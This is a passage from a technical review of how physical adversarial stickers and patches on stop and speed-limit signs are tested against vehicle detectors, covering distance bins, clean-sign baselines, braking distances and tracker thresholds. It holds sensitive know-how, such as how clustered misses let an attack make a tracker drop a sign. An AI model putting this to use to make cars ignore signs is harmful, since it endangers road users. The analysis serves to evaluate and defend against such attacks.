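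After their grid tests, Jia and colleagues ran a road test on a sunny day. The vehicle drove at 20–30 km/h over the last 30 m before the sign, and the researchers scored between 525 and 824 frames for each attack. The hiding attack succeeded in 96.5% of frames, the targeted misclassification in 92.9%, the untargeted one in 90.5% and the appearing attack in 60.5%. At 30 frames a second, one pass over that distance gives 108 to 162 frames, so each rate probably comes from three to eight passes.

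The 92.9% is higher than expected from the grid results. In the grid, with a low sign and a head-on camera, the same attack succeeded in 54% of frames between 20 and 25 m and almost never beyond that. Even if it succeeded in every frame within 20 m, those rates would average only 76% at a constant speed. The formula leaves out frames in which the detector misreads the clean sign, which happens mostly at long range, but excluding everything beyond 25 m raises the maximum only to 91%. A driver slowing down near the sign or a sign mounted higher than in the grid could explain the rest.

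In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against hiding attacks and, for comparison, an undefended detector. They attached a printed patch, of a type designed by Wang, Luo and colleagues, to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera toward it from 20 m away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m, then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, 100% between 8 and 4 m and 46% between 4 and 1 m. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure at long range to the camera, which could not capture the pattern from that far away, and the drop at close range to the patch's design, which had rarely included such close views.

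The same team entered a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, which recorded the approach at 20 km/h with an industrial camera taking ten frames a second. The researchers received the recordings afterwards, so they could not repeat a run that went badly. Two versions of the patch succeeded against the undefended detector in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames. Against the defense's two modes, the first version succeeded in 31.0% and 34.5% of frames. Its three rates match 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29, and the second version's three rates match whole numbers out of 32. If those are the real totals, each rate covers about three seconds of driving, or about 16 to 18 m of road.

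In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, also tested a defense. They approached a printed stop sign from 50 m in a test vehicle with a front camera and an on-board processor. The sign fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, but a second network that traces object outlines still found it. They give no success rate, so the run shows that the attack can work in a moving vehicle but not how often.

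The table sets these designs side by side.

| Test | Camera | Speed | Farthest distance | Sign | Frames and runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Phone on car | 0–32 km/h | 76 m | Stop sign, straight road | Every 10th frame, two videos | 100% and 84.8%; 87.5% on second classifier |
| *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* | – | Simulated drive | – | Printed stop signs | – | Most frames read correctly |
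| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Video, no vehicle | – | 9 m | Stop sign, outdoors | Video frames | 72.5% poster, 63.5% stickers |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | GoPro behind windshield | 16 km/h | 25 m | Left of road, 2 m high | Every 5th frame, if software detects a sign; three runs per sign | 52.5% to 96.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Two phones | Moved in 5 m stretches | 25 m | Stop sign at 0° to 60° | All frames | Hiding: 60% at 0°, 83% at 60° |
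| Jia and colleagues | Phone | 20–30 km/h | 30 m | Within 30° of head-on | 525 to 824 frames per attack | 60.5% to 96.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, private road | Camera on vehicle | – | 20 m | Stop sign | – | No effect beyond 12 m, 100% at 8–4 m |
| Wu and colleagues, challenge | Industrial camera | 20 km/h | – | Stop sign | 10 frames a second, probably 29 and 32 frames | 75.9% and 71.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Front camera of test vehicle | – | 50 m | Printed stop sign | – | Fooled at 25 m and 20 m, no rate |

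The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ in the software under attack, what counts as a success and which frames are included in the denominator.

### What movement does to the picture

A drive adds several effects that a camera on a tripod avoids. Motion blur is the easiest to calculate. As a car approaches a sign at the roadside, the sign drifts toward the edge of the picture, and it moves a little while the shutter is open. The pinhole relation gives the length of the smear as a share of a sticker's width:

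blur / sticker width = X v t / (w D)

Motion blur smears a sticker by a share of its width equal to Xvt/(wD), where X is the sideways distance from the camera's path to the sign, v the car's speed, t the exposure time, w the sticker's width and D the distance still to travel. The focal length cancels out, so a longer lens doesn't help. For a 10 cm sticker on a sign 3 m to the side, photographed from a car at 25 mph with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the smear covers 17% of the sticker at 20 m, 34% at 10 m and 48% at 7 m. At the 16 km/h used by Sitawarin and colleagues, these shares shrink by 60%. If the car drives straight at the sign, X = 0 and there is no sideways blur. Bright sun allows much shorter exposures, which reduce the blur in proportion.

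Vibration matters more when the sign is farther away. When a bump tilts the camera, the whole image shifts by the same number of pixels at any distance. If the Waymo camera tilts at 5° a second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the image by about 1.8 pixels. That is a third of a 10 cm sticker's width at 40 m, but very little of it at 5 m. Jia and colleagues added artificial blur when they designed their signs, to imitate camera shake.

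A camera with automatic exposure also adjusts to the whole scene, so the sign's brightness and contrast can change from one frame to the next when the car leaves the shade or the background changes from trees to bright sky.

Phones then compress the video, which removes fine detail. This seems to have little effect on large patches. Wu and colleagues pasted four hiding attacks into 256 photographs of stop signs and compressed the pictures as JPEGs, and the success rates changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points. Compression might weaken faint changes spread over a whole sign more, and video compression is harsher than JPEG in scenes with a lot of movement. A vehicle's software may receive its frames before any compression, in which case a phone video has less detail than the software would receive.

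The background and the sign's position in the frame also change. This has little effect on a classifier that receives a tight crop, but it may affect a detector. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and makes separate predictions for each, so a pattern has to work in every cell the sign passes through. In the Waymo camera's image, a sign 3 m to the side moves across more than four of the 19 columns as the car goes from 40 m to 10 m away. *Seeing isn't Believing* also found that detectors are sensitive to a sign's surroundings. A stop sign on a pole outdoors is easier to recognize than the same sign in an unlikely place.

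Finally, the sign's apparent size changes continuously during the drive, so a single run can test an attack across a range of distances. On a private road, Wu and colleagues found in one approach that the patch failed beyond 12 m and weakened in the last 4 m.

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of movement. Eykholt and colleagues changed the distances, the angles and the light along with the motion when they went from the laboratory to the road. Researchers could test movement separately by filming the same sign with the same camera, first from a car parked at several distances and then from the car driving past.

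### What most runs leave out

No drive-by run with a stated speed went above 20 mph (32 km/h). Low speeds reduce motion blur and also shorten the distance a car needs to stop. At the comfortable deceleration of 3.4 m/s² used earlier, a car needs about 3 m to stop from 16 km/h, 10 m from 30 km/h and 28 m from 50 km/h. To stop comfortably from 50 km/h, a car must therefore recognize the sign from more than 28 m away, which is farther out than Sitawarin and colleagues started recording. Tests on speed limit signs have a similar problem. Jia and colleagues chose a 40 km/h sign because such signs usually stand on freeway exit ramps, where drivers arrive much faster than the 20–30 km/h of the road test.

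The sign's position is often unrealistic too. In countries that drive on the right, most signs stand on the right, but Eykholt and colleagues drove toward the sign, and Sitawarin and colleagues placed theirs on the left. The roadside recordings by Wang, Luo and colleagues avoid this problem.

Drive-by tests rarely include curves. On a bend, the sign may come into view late and from the side, so the software gets fewer frames and less favorable angles. That could help a hiding attack, which has to keep the sign undetected for fewer frames, and hurt an appearing attack, which has fewer chances to cause a false detection.

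Traffic is hard to include safely, and Wu and colleagues did their run on a private road. On a public road, a truck ahead can cover the sign for much of the approach. A car stopped in a queue 15 m from the sign records hundreds of nearly identical frames, so if the attack works at that distance, the per-frame success rate for the drive will be very high.

The camera is usually a phone or an action camera. Jia and colleagues used phones with 64 and 16 megapixels. Phones often sharpen, brighten and stabilize their videos. Extra detail makes a clean sign easier to detect but also preserves more of the attacker's pattern, so a phone test can overstate or understate an attack's success. Field of view matters as much as resolution. The challenge camera covered 74.5° horizontally, compared with about 50° for the Waymo camera. With the same number of pixels across the image, a sign would appear only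 62% as wide in the challenge camera's image. Wu and colleagues made their two versions of the patch, for lower and higher image resolution, because the signs appeared so small.

Jia and colleagues also drove a production car past the sign and read the car's own display. This method removes the doubt about the camera, but it gives the tester one result per drive and no frames to examine.

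## How do the distance range and the clean-sign baseline change the success rate?

Wang, Luo and colleagues divided the approach in their roadside recordings into nine distance bins between 45 m and 4 m and published the average over the frames in each bin. Their results show how much a per-frame rate depends on where testers start recording.

One of the stop signs that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested carried a copy of the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used in 2018 to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLO v2 missed the stop sign, for the sign with stickers and for a clean one. Wang, Luo and colleagues published the figures in the first two percentage columns, some of them as detection rates. The last column is the difference between those two columns, which they did not publish.

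| Distance | Clean sign missed | Sign with stickers missed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four bins) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### Three success rates for one sign

The plain average of the nine bins is 71.2%, which is the overall success rate that Wang, Luo and colleagues report. Wang, Xie and colleagues later printed the same values for the six nearest bins only, up to 30 m, and their average is 56.8%. (They label the nearest bin 0–5 m, although the recordings stop at 4 m.)

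Wang, Luo and colleagues give a third figure, 33.1%, for what they call the system-critical range, the distances at which a missed sign can affect whether the car stops. This figure is the average of the three bins from 5 to 20 m. Averaging the same bins also gives the published figures for three revised versions of the stickers (54.7%, 67.1% and 84.6%), so the range almost certainly covers 5 to 20 m.

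The success rate rises from 33.1% to 71.2% with the same stickers and detector. Every bin beyond 20 m adds a result of about 100%, so a longer recording gives a higher average. If the recording had started at 70 m and YOLO v2 had missed the sign in the five extra bins too, the success rate would have been 81.5%.

A long distance range also hides differences between attacks. The best revised version raised the average success rate over 4–45 m from 71.2% to 87.8%, but between 5 and 20 m it raised the rate from 33.1% to 84.6%. The gain is smaller over the full range because both versions are at about 100% in the five far bins.

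The distance range can also change which attack ranks higher. In a separate simulated test, Wang, Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the stickers at distances from 4 to 35 m. The first had an average success rate of 70.5% and the second 51.9%. Between 5 and 20 m, the averages were 62.2% and 2.4%. In the nearest bin, however, the second version hid the sign in 98.6% of frames and the first in only 6.7%.

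### What an unaltered sign scores

YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 m, so the successes in the five far bins are due to the detector and the camera, not the stickers. If the clean sign were scored as an attack, its success rate over the full range would be 66.4%, compared with 71.2% for the sign with stickers.

The difference between these two numbers is the attack gain. For any group of frames, such as one distance bin,

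attack gain = failure rate of the altered sign − failure rate of the clean sign

*AdvScene* uses attack gain for hiding attacks and untargeted misclassification, because a detector can miss a clean sign, or a classifier can mislabel it, when the view is difficult. For targeted attacks it reports the plain success rate, which is reasonable because software seldom gives a clean sign the particular wrong label an attacker has chosen.

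The stickers' attack gain averages 4.8 points over all nine bins, 7.2 points over the six bins up to 30 m, and 0.6 points over the three bins from 5 to 20 m. In this last range, which matters most for braking, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign in 32.5% of frames and the altered one in 33.1%.

The stickers did have an effect close to the sign. Over the four bins where YOLO v2 could detect a clean sign at all, from 4 to 20 m, the average gain is 10.9 points. It rises to 13 points if the two negative values, −4.9 and −3.3, count as zero, which is arguably fairer because both could be due to chance. Even with 400 independent frames per sign in each bin, chance would typically shift a difference by about 3 points, and the shift is probably larger here because neighboring frames are far from independent. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that the stickers made the sign easier to detect,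 and the stickers probably had no effect between 10 and 20 m.

The researchers recorded five combinations of attack and detector in the same way, so the same subtraction works for all of them. The attacks come from Eykholt and colleagues, from *Seeing isn't Believing* and from Jia and colleagues.

| Attack | Detector | Success rate, 4–45 m | Clean sign missed | Attack gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
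| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 14.9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 |

The attack with the highest success rate, 71.2%, has the lowest gain. Faster R-CNN detected the clean sign in every frame out to 45 m, so the attack caused all of the 5.2% success rate against it. That attack therefore added slightly more misses than the one with the 71.2% success rate. The success rates in the third column largely follow the distance at which each detector can detect a clean sign.

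The gains are still averages over a range, so they don't show at which distances an attack worked. On YOLO v5, most of the gain falls between 25 and 40 m. On Faster R-CNN, it falls entirely between 40 and 45 m, and on YOLO v2 almost entirely in the last 6 m. These three cases would affect a car at city speed very differently.

### Subtracting the baseline or filtering by it

Attack gain is one of two common ways to use a clean-sign baseline. The other, an older formula by Eykholt and colleagues, leaves out every position where the software misread the clean sign. That formula works well if the software always fails at some positions and always succeeds at others, but badly if it fails at random from one frame to the next, as a detector often does near the limit of its range.

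If testers pair each frame of the altered sign with one of the clean sign in the 15 to 20 m bin, only the 31.3% of pairs in which YOLO v2 detects the clean sign count toward the success rate. If the misses are random, YOLO v2 misses the altered sign in 65.4% of those pairs, the same share as in the other pairs. The success rate is therefore 65.4% with or without the clean-sign baseline, although the stickers had no visible effect in this bin.

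Jia and colleagues' formula for hiding attacks also requires the detector to find the clean sign, but it divides by all frames. With the same numbers, it gives 0.313 × 0.654, or 20.5%, which is lower but still well above zero. Subtraction gives −3.3 points, the only one of the three results that a reader would interpret correctly.

Real misses are rarely fully random, since the background and the light affect both recordings in similar ways, so the error from filtering is smaller than it would be with random misses. Testers can't tell how small unless they film the clean sign several times and check whether the detector fails at the same distances each time. Subtraction is convenient for video because it needs no pairing of frames.

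Attack gain can't exceed the share of frames in which the software detects the clean sign. The best of the revised stickers hid the sign in every frame between 15 and 20 m, but the gain there was only 31.3 points because YOLO v2 detected the clean sign in only 31.3% of frames at that distance. A low gain can therefore result from weak stickers or from a detector that often misses the clean sign.

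One remedy is to report the share of correct results that the attack removed. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) does this for patterns meant to stop cameras from reading license plates. Many readings failed even without a pattern, so the paper reports the percentage reduction in the rate of correct readings instead of the share of misread plates. By that measure, the revised stickers on the sign score 100% between 15 and 20 m. The original stickers score 41.8% in the nearest distance bin and 10% in the next. These scores equal their gains because the clean sign was detected in every frame in both bins.

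The percentage reduction becomes unstable where the clean sign is hard to detect. Between 15 and 20 m, detection rose from 31.3% for the clean sign to 34.6% for the one with the original stickers, a difference of only 3.3 percentage points but a relative increase of more than 10%. Beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 detected neither sign, so the percentage is undefined and the test can't show whether the stickers have any effect. It is best to publish both failure rates for each distance bin, so that readers can calculate either measure.

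Both measures still include the effect of covering part of the sign. To account for this, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, which displays its patches on a screen, adds two baselines, one with the screen black and one with it showing random noise. If the black screen lowers the detector's confidence as much as the patch does, the pattern itself contributes nothing.

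### How many frames each distance contributes

The averages so far weight every bin equally, but a camera in a moving car doesn't record the same number of frames in each bin. Wang, Luo and colleagues derived how the frames from an approach are distributed across the sign's apparent sizes, using only the pinhole relation and a constant speed.

A car starts at a distance D₀ from the sign and drives at speed v, while its camera takes η frames per second. After F frames it has driven for F/η seconds, so its distance from the sign is

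D = D₀ − vF / η

By the pinhole relation, s = fL / D, so replacing D with fL / s and solving for F gives the number of frames taken by the time the sign has grown to s pixels:

F(s) = (η / v) × (D₀ − fL / s)

The derivative of F shows how many frames the camera takes while the sign grows by one pixel:

dF/ds = ηfL / (vs²)

The number of frames per pixel of growth is therefore proportional to 1/s², because a distant sign grows slowly. In the Waymo camera described earlier, a sign 75 cm wide grows from 38 to 39 pixels while the car drives about a meter, from 40 to 39 m. At 5 m, it grows by a pixel for every 1.6 cm the car drives. At 25 mph (40 km/h) and 20 frames a second, the camera takes about 1.9 frames per pixel of growth at 40 m and about 0.03 at 5 m, a ratio of 64.

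Wang, Luo and colleagues checked this in a driving simulator by recording the size of the stop sign over 30 runs at 25 mph, and the distribution had the predicted shape. Earlier attacks were designed as if all sizes within a range were equally common. That assumption also affects scoring, because a tester who resizes a sign digitally in equal steps, say from 34 to 380 pixels, tests mostly large, close-up signs.

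The derivation assumes a constant speed, but a car that obeys a stop sign slows down, so its camera records more frames close to the sign. A car that brakes at a constant rate a takes √(2x/a) seconds to cover its last x meters. At 3.4 m/s², the comfortable rate used earlier, the last 5 m take 1.7 seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames a second records 34 frames. At a steady 25 mph, the same 5 m take less than half a second, and the camera records about 9 frames.

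The next table applies these weights to the YOLO v2 results. Every row uses the same nine distance bins from 4 to 45 m, and only the share of frames in each bin changes. For the braking car, the calculation assumes that the car approaches at 25 mph, films at 20 frames a second and stops 4 m from the sign.

| Weighting | Sign with stickers missed | Clean sign missed | Attack gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
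| Every bin counts equally | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| Car drives past at a steady speed | 74.1% | 72.9% | 1.2 |
| Car brakes and stops | 59.8% | 52.6% | 7.2 |
| Car brakes, stops and waits 3 seconds | 53.3% | 33.6% | 19.7 |
| Every pixel of sign width counts equally | 34.0% | 21.4% | 12.6 |

The steady drive gives the highest success rate and the lowest gain. This is because many of its frames come from beyond 20 m, where YOLO v2 misses every stop sign, even a clean one, and few come from the last few meters, where the stickers worked. Weighting every pixel equally cuts the success rate by more than half, because two-thirds of the weight then falls on the last 6 m.

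The row with the 3-second wait has the highest gain, but that gain is misleading. While the car waits, the camera takes 60 more frames from 4 m away, and the stickers hide the sign in about 42% of them. Those frames account for most of the 19.7-point gain, but they can't affect whether the car obeyed the sign because it has already stopped. Testers can avoid this problem by ending the recording when the car stops or by giving results for each bin.

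### Frames too late for braking

From a speed v, the braking distance at a constant deceleration a is

d = v² / (2a)

At 25 mph and 3.4 m/s², this gives 18.4 m. *4.11 Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's guidance for road designers, uses the same deceleration and lists 60.0 ft (18.3 m) for this speed. According to the guidance, about 90% of drivers brake harder than this, and a driver braking at this rate can still steer on a wet road. At 6.0 m/s², the harder of the two rates Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated, the distance is 10.4 m.

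Wang, Luo and colleagues use the minimum braking distance as the near limit of the system-critical range. At shorter distances, the car can't stop before the line even if the detector reports the sign in every frame. The far limit is the greatest distance at which the detector still finds the clean sign in a small share of frames. Beyond it, the detector would miss the sign even without an attack.

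The distance range depends on the car's speed and on the detector. The published averages match a range of 5–20 m for YOLO v2, 5–30 m for YOLO v3 and 5–35 m for YOLO v5. The near limit of 5 m is generous, since a car braking at 6.0 m/s² can stop in that distance only from about 17 mph or less. At 25 mph, the whole 5–10 m bin lies inside the braking distance, even in an emergency stop. Without that bin, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 44.6% of frames, compared with the published 33.1%. However, the detector missed the clean sign in 48.7% of frames, so the gain over the clean sign is negative.

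YOLO v2 barely has a critical range at comfortable deceleration. It starts to detect the clean sign about 20 m away, and a car at 25 mph has to brake from 18.4 m. At 30 mph, the car has to brake from 26 m, before YOLO v2 can detect the sign. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the revised stickers in a simulated car, they published stop-line crossing rates only for speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. For YOLO v2, that left 25 mph. This rule applies the clean-sign baseline to whole drives, because a test can't measure the stickers' effect at a speed where the car also runs an unaltered stop sign.

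The grid that Eykholt and colleagues used extends to 40 ft, but a car travelling at 25 mph needs 60 ft to brake comfortably. Even with emergency braking at 6.0 m/s², only the farthest position in the grid is beyond the car's braking distance. A distance of 40 ft is enough for a comfortable stop from about 20 mph.

### When near frames count

Wang, Luo and colleagues designed the system-critical range for one question, whether a self-driving car stops at a stop sign. For other questions, the near frames can matter at least as much as the far ones.

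Speed limit displays are the clearest case. The production cars described earlier show a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, so the software can use every frame until the sign leaves the picture. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers systems that tell drivers the speed limit and help them keep to it, allows even more time. A car must determine the limit within 2 seconds of passing the sign, and at 50 km/h it drives 28 m in that time. If a test of such a display leaves the last 5 or 10 m out of its average, it drops the frames in which the sign is largest and sharpest.

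(The deadline applies to signs without significant damage, and the regulation gives vandalism as an example of damage. It probably doesn't oblige a car to read a sign covered in stickers.)

Near frames matter even more for a display with spatial memorization, because a hiding attack then has to keep working to the end, and the stickers on YOLO v2 failed in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 m. For misclassification attacks, Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the nearest stretch of road decides what the driver sees if a later reading of a speed limit sign replaces an earlier one, while the farthest stretch decides if the first reading stays. They did not test which of the two their cars do, so a test of a misclassification attack should report both ends of the approach separately.

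Late warnings are less useful, but they can still help. The Federal Highway Administration, the US agency for roads, gives normal reaction times of about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, while road designers assume 2.5 seconds. Suppose a car traveling at 25 mph displays a stop-sign warning 15 m from the line. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6.0 m/s² crosses the line at about 15 mph instead of 25 mph. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds crosses the line before braking.

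To stop comfortably at the line, a driver needs a warning much earlier than a self-driving car needs to detect the sign. With the 2.5-second reaction time that road designers assume, the stopping distance at 25 mph is 151.9 ft (46 m), according to TxDOT, slightly longer than the whole range that Wang, Luo and colleagues recorded. Distant frames therefore matter more for a warning system than for a car that brakes by itself, and a detector that detects no stop signs beyond 20 m gives the driver too little warning even when the signs have no stickers.

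A late detection can also help a car that brakes automatically. If the car starts braking at 6.0 m/s² when it is 10 m from the line, it still crosses the line, but at about 5 mph. If it starts at 5 m, it crosses at about 18 mph. If a test records only whether the car crossed the line, both count as complete successes for the attacker, although the first would probably do far less harm. Recording the speed at the line would distinguish the two cases.

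Braking distance also shrinks quickly at low speeds, to about 3 m at 10 mph. In slow traffic, or when a car creeps forward in a queue at a junction, the frames from the last 5 to 10 m determine whether it stops. The 40 ft grid is a good range for these situations.

With appearing attacks, the far frames usually matter most, because the car has to see the false sign early enough to react. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in every trial with their own attack and in none with the older attacks they used for comparison. They attribute this mainly to the vehicle recognizing their sign from farther away, which gave it more time to react. An appearing attack that works only in the last few meters may have a high success rate in a short-range grid and still never make the car stop.

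## How often must single frames fail before a vehicle misses the sign?

Researchers usually apply one of two rules to turn a per-frame rate into a result for the vehicle's whole approach to the sign. One rule takes a vote over several frames to decide what a sign says, and the other uses a tracker to decide whether a sign is there. The same per-frame rate can make an attack almost certain to succeed under one rule and almost certain to fail under the other.

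### Voting over sampled frames

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 25 mph (40 km/h) and its software classifies three frames a second, which is every tenth frame of ordinary video. The car takes 2.4 seconds to drive from 45 m to 18.4 m, where it has to start braking at the comfortable rate used earlier. The software therefore gets about seven votes, and the attacker needs four. If each frame fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least four failures is

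P = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 7

If a vehicle takes a majority vote over seven frames that fail independently, per-frame failure rates of 45%, 60% and 85% become 39%, 71% and 99% chances of missing the sign. Voting moves rates away from 50%, and more votes move them further, so with 25 votes a per-frame rate of 60% becomes 85%.

A targeted attack is harder than these numbers suggest, because the attacker's label has to win the vote. If the classifier labels half of the misread frames "Yield" and the other half "Speed Limit 45", the attack may prevent "Stop" from winning without making the attacker's label win.

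When a hiding attack works, the detector returns no box, so the classifier receives no picture and there is no label to vote on. The outcome then depends on the tracker.

### Creating and deleting a track

The trackers in these studies create a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames and delete it once the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. A single detection that matches the track resets the count of misses to zero.

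Wang, Luo and colleagues tried three settings, taken from the open-source driving systems Autoware.AI and Baidu Apollo and from a research paper on tracking. The research setting defines H as 0.2 seconds of frames and R as 2 seconds. That is 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames a second, but 6 and 60 at 30 frames a second, so a value of R in frames is hard to interpret without the frame rate.

If frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all R frames of a given stretch would be p^R, where p is the per-frame miss rate. The table gives this chance for four values of p.

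| Setting | H | R | 70% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 17% | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 12% | 53% | 74% | 89% |
| Research setting, 20 frames a second | 4 | 40 | under 0.001% | 1.5% | 13% | 45% |
| Research setting, 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 30% |

An attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would make the tracker delete an existing track about half the time with the Apollo setting, and one time in 70 with the research setting at 20 frames a second.

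These figures are for one fixed stretch, but a run of misses can start anywhere in the approach. Call the number of frames in the approach n. As long as n is no more than 2R, the chance of at least one run of R misses is

P = p^R × [1 + (n − R)(1 − p)]

The drive from 45 m to 18.4 m gives n = 48 frames at 20 frames a second, and the track is deleted after R = 40 missed frames in a row. Such a run can start at the first frame, or right after a detection at any of n − R later points. Two separate runs don't fit into 48 frames, so the probabilities of these starts can be added. The chance that the track is deleted before the braking point is 2.7% at a per-frame failure rate of 90%, 18% at 95% and 52% at 98%.

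All of this assumes that the track already exists. If the attack works from the moment the sign comes into range, it only has to prevent H detections in a row, which is far easier. With H = 4 and the same 48 frames, a track forms in 81% of approaches if the detector misses the sign in half of the frames, in 23% if it misses 70%, and in 0.4% if it misses 90%. Under the research setting, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames almost always keeps a new track from forming but almost never removes an existing one, so where along the road it starts to work matters more than its average success rate.

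The same asymmetry helps appearing attacks. A printed pattern that produces a false sign in half of the frames will usually cause the required four consecutive detections during the approach, and the tracker then keeps the false sign through gaps of up to 2 seconds.

### Why 98% can fall short

The best-known statement of the problem is *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They argued that an attack on a detector needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, and that no existing attack came close. (This is a different Jia from the one behind the grid of 25 cells.)

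At 30 frames a second, the recommended R is 60, so an attack has to succeed on 60 frames in a row. An attack that fails on every 60th frame has a success rate of 98.3% but never succeeds on 60 in a row.

This is the worst spacing for the attacker. If frames failed independently at the same 98.3% rate, the detector would miss the sign in all 60 frames of a given stretch about 36% of the time. If the failures bunch together, a much lower rate is enough. When the detector misses the sign in 60 consecutive frames of a 240-frame drive and finds it in the other 180, the per-frame failure rate is 25%, and the tracker still drops the sign. An attack therefore doesn't need a 98% failure rate to succeed, and even that rate doesn't guarantee success.

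The figure also depends on R. The same formula, (R − 1)/R, gives 97.5% for R = 40, 83% for the Apollo setting and 80% for the Autoware.AI setting. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* notes that real systems usually use smaller values than recommended, which would lower its headline number.

The experiments ran YOLO v3 on 20 digitally altered driving clips at 30 frames a second, and the targets were vehicles, not signs. An attack that only erased the target needed R consecutive frames to be sure of success. With fewer frames it still succeeded up to about 25% of the time, because the car's heading sometimes changed during the gap and the reappearing object no longer matched the position the tracker predicted. A tracker could plausibly lose a stop sign on a bend in the same way. The researchers' own attack, which displaced the detected box, succeeded nearly every time with three frames.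 A tracker can therefore be defeated without a long run of misses, although none of these studies tried this on a printed sign.

### Neighboring frames fail together

Real frames are not independent. Neighboring ones are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next.

Correlation between frames raises the chance that a hiding attack deletes a track, bringing it closer to the per-frame rate. If the average per-frame miss rate stays at 90% but the chance of a miss rises to 98% right after another miss, the chance of 40 misses in a row is 0.9 × 0.98³⁹, or 41%, compared with 1.5% for independent frames. If all frames of an approach fail or succeed together, the chance is 90%.

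Correlation between frames also groups the detections, which helps the car. In the same model, a detector that finds the sign in one frame has an 82% chance of finding it in the next. The chance of four detections in a row at any given point is therefore 5.5%, compared with 0.01% if frames were independent, so an attack that seemed almost certain to keep a track from forming is much less certain to do so. In a majority vote, correlation reduces the number of independent votes. The attack that succeeds in 60% of frames and won 71% of seven-frame votes drops back toward 60%.

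Misses also group by distance. In the private-road test by Wu and colleagues, the undefended detector found the patched sign up to frame 125 and began a run of misses at frame 126, once the camera was close enough to capture the pattern. The attack could therefore only delete an existing track, not prevent one from forming. The patch worked fully from 8 m to 4 m, a distance a car at 25 mph covers in 7 frames at 20 frames a second. That is enough to delete a track with R = 5 or 6 but far too few frames with R = 40. In either case, a car at that speed should already have been braking for some time.

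Wang, Luo and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car reacts to the detections and its movement changes what comes next. These tests lack the first kind of correlation because they drop detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance bin. This keeps the trend over distance but makes neighboring frames within a bin independent. The independence makes no difference where the detector nearly always or nearly never finds the sign, but at rates in between it makes runs of misses and runs of detections too short. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would have avoided the problem.

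### The best 50 frames

Because runs matter, some researchers report a windowed score, the highest success rate in any n consecutive frames. If mᵢ is 1 when the attack succeeds in frame i and 0 when it fails, the score is

best rate(n) = maximum over k of (m_k + m_(k+1) + … + m_(k+n−1)) / n

Shen and colleagues credit the score to *Seeing isn't Believing*, which used 100 frames. They used 50 because most of their simulated approaches ended within 100 frames.

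Taking the highest success rate in any window of consecutive frames makes an attack look more effective than it is over the whole approach. If an attack succeeds in 60 consecutive frames out of 200, its per-frame rate is 30%, but its best rate over 50 consecutive frames is 100%. Chance also raises the maximum. If an attack succeeds at random in half of 200 frames, its best rate over 50 consecutive frames will usually be a little over 60%, and a shorter window or a longer video raises that further.

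The best attack success rate over 50 frames can also reach 100% on a sign with no stickers. YOLO v2 missed the unaltered stop sign in every frame beyond 20 m, and a car driving at 25 mph and filming at 30 frames a second records 67 frames as it goes from 45 m to 20 m away.

Stop-sign tests by Shen and colleagues show how much this score can differ from the outcome of a drive. They rebuilt three hiding attacks and ran them against a simulated car at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, ten times per configuration. The tracker used H = 4 and R = 40 at 20 frames a second. The table gives the results for one of the three, *ShapeShifter*, a 2018 attack on Faster R-CNN, at noon in sunny weather with one version of the driving software. The last column is calculated from the tracker setting and the braking distance, as explained below.

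| Speed | Frames hidden within 10 m | Within 20 m | Best 50 frames | Runs in which the car crossed the line | Where 40 misses in a row must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 78.8% | 100% | 100% | 12 m to 3 m |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 82.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 20 m to 7 m |
| 20 mph | 100% | 87.8% | 100% | 0% | 30 m to 12 m |
| 25 mph | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 0% | 41 m to 18 m |
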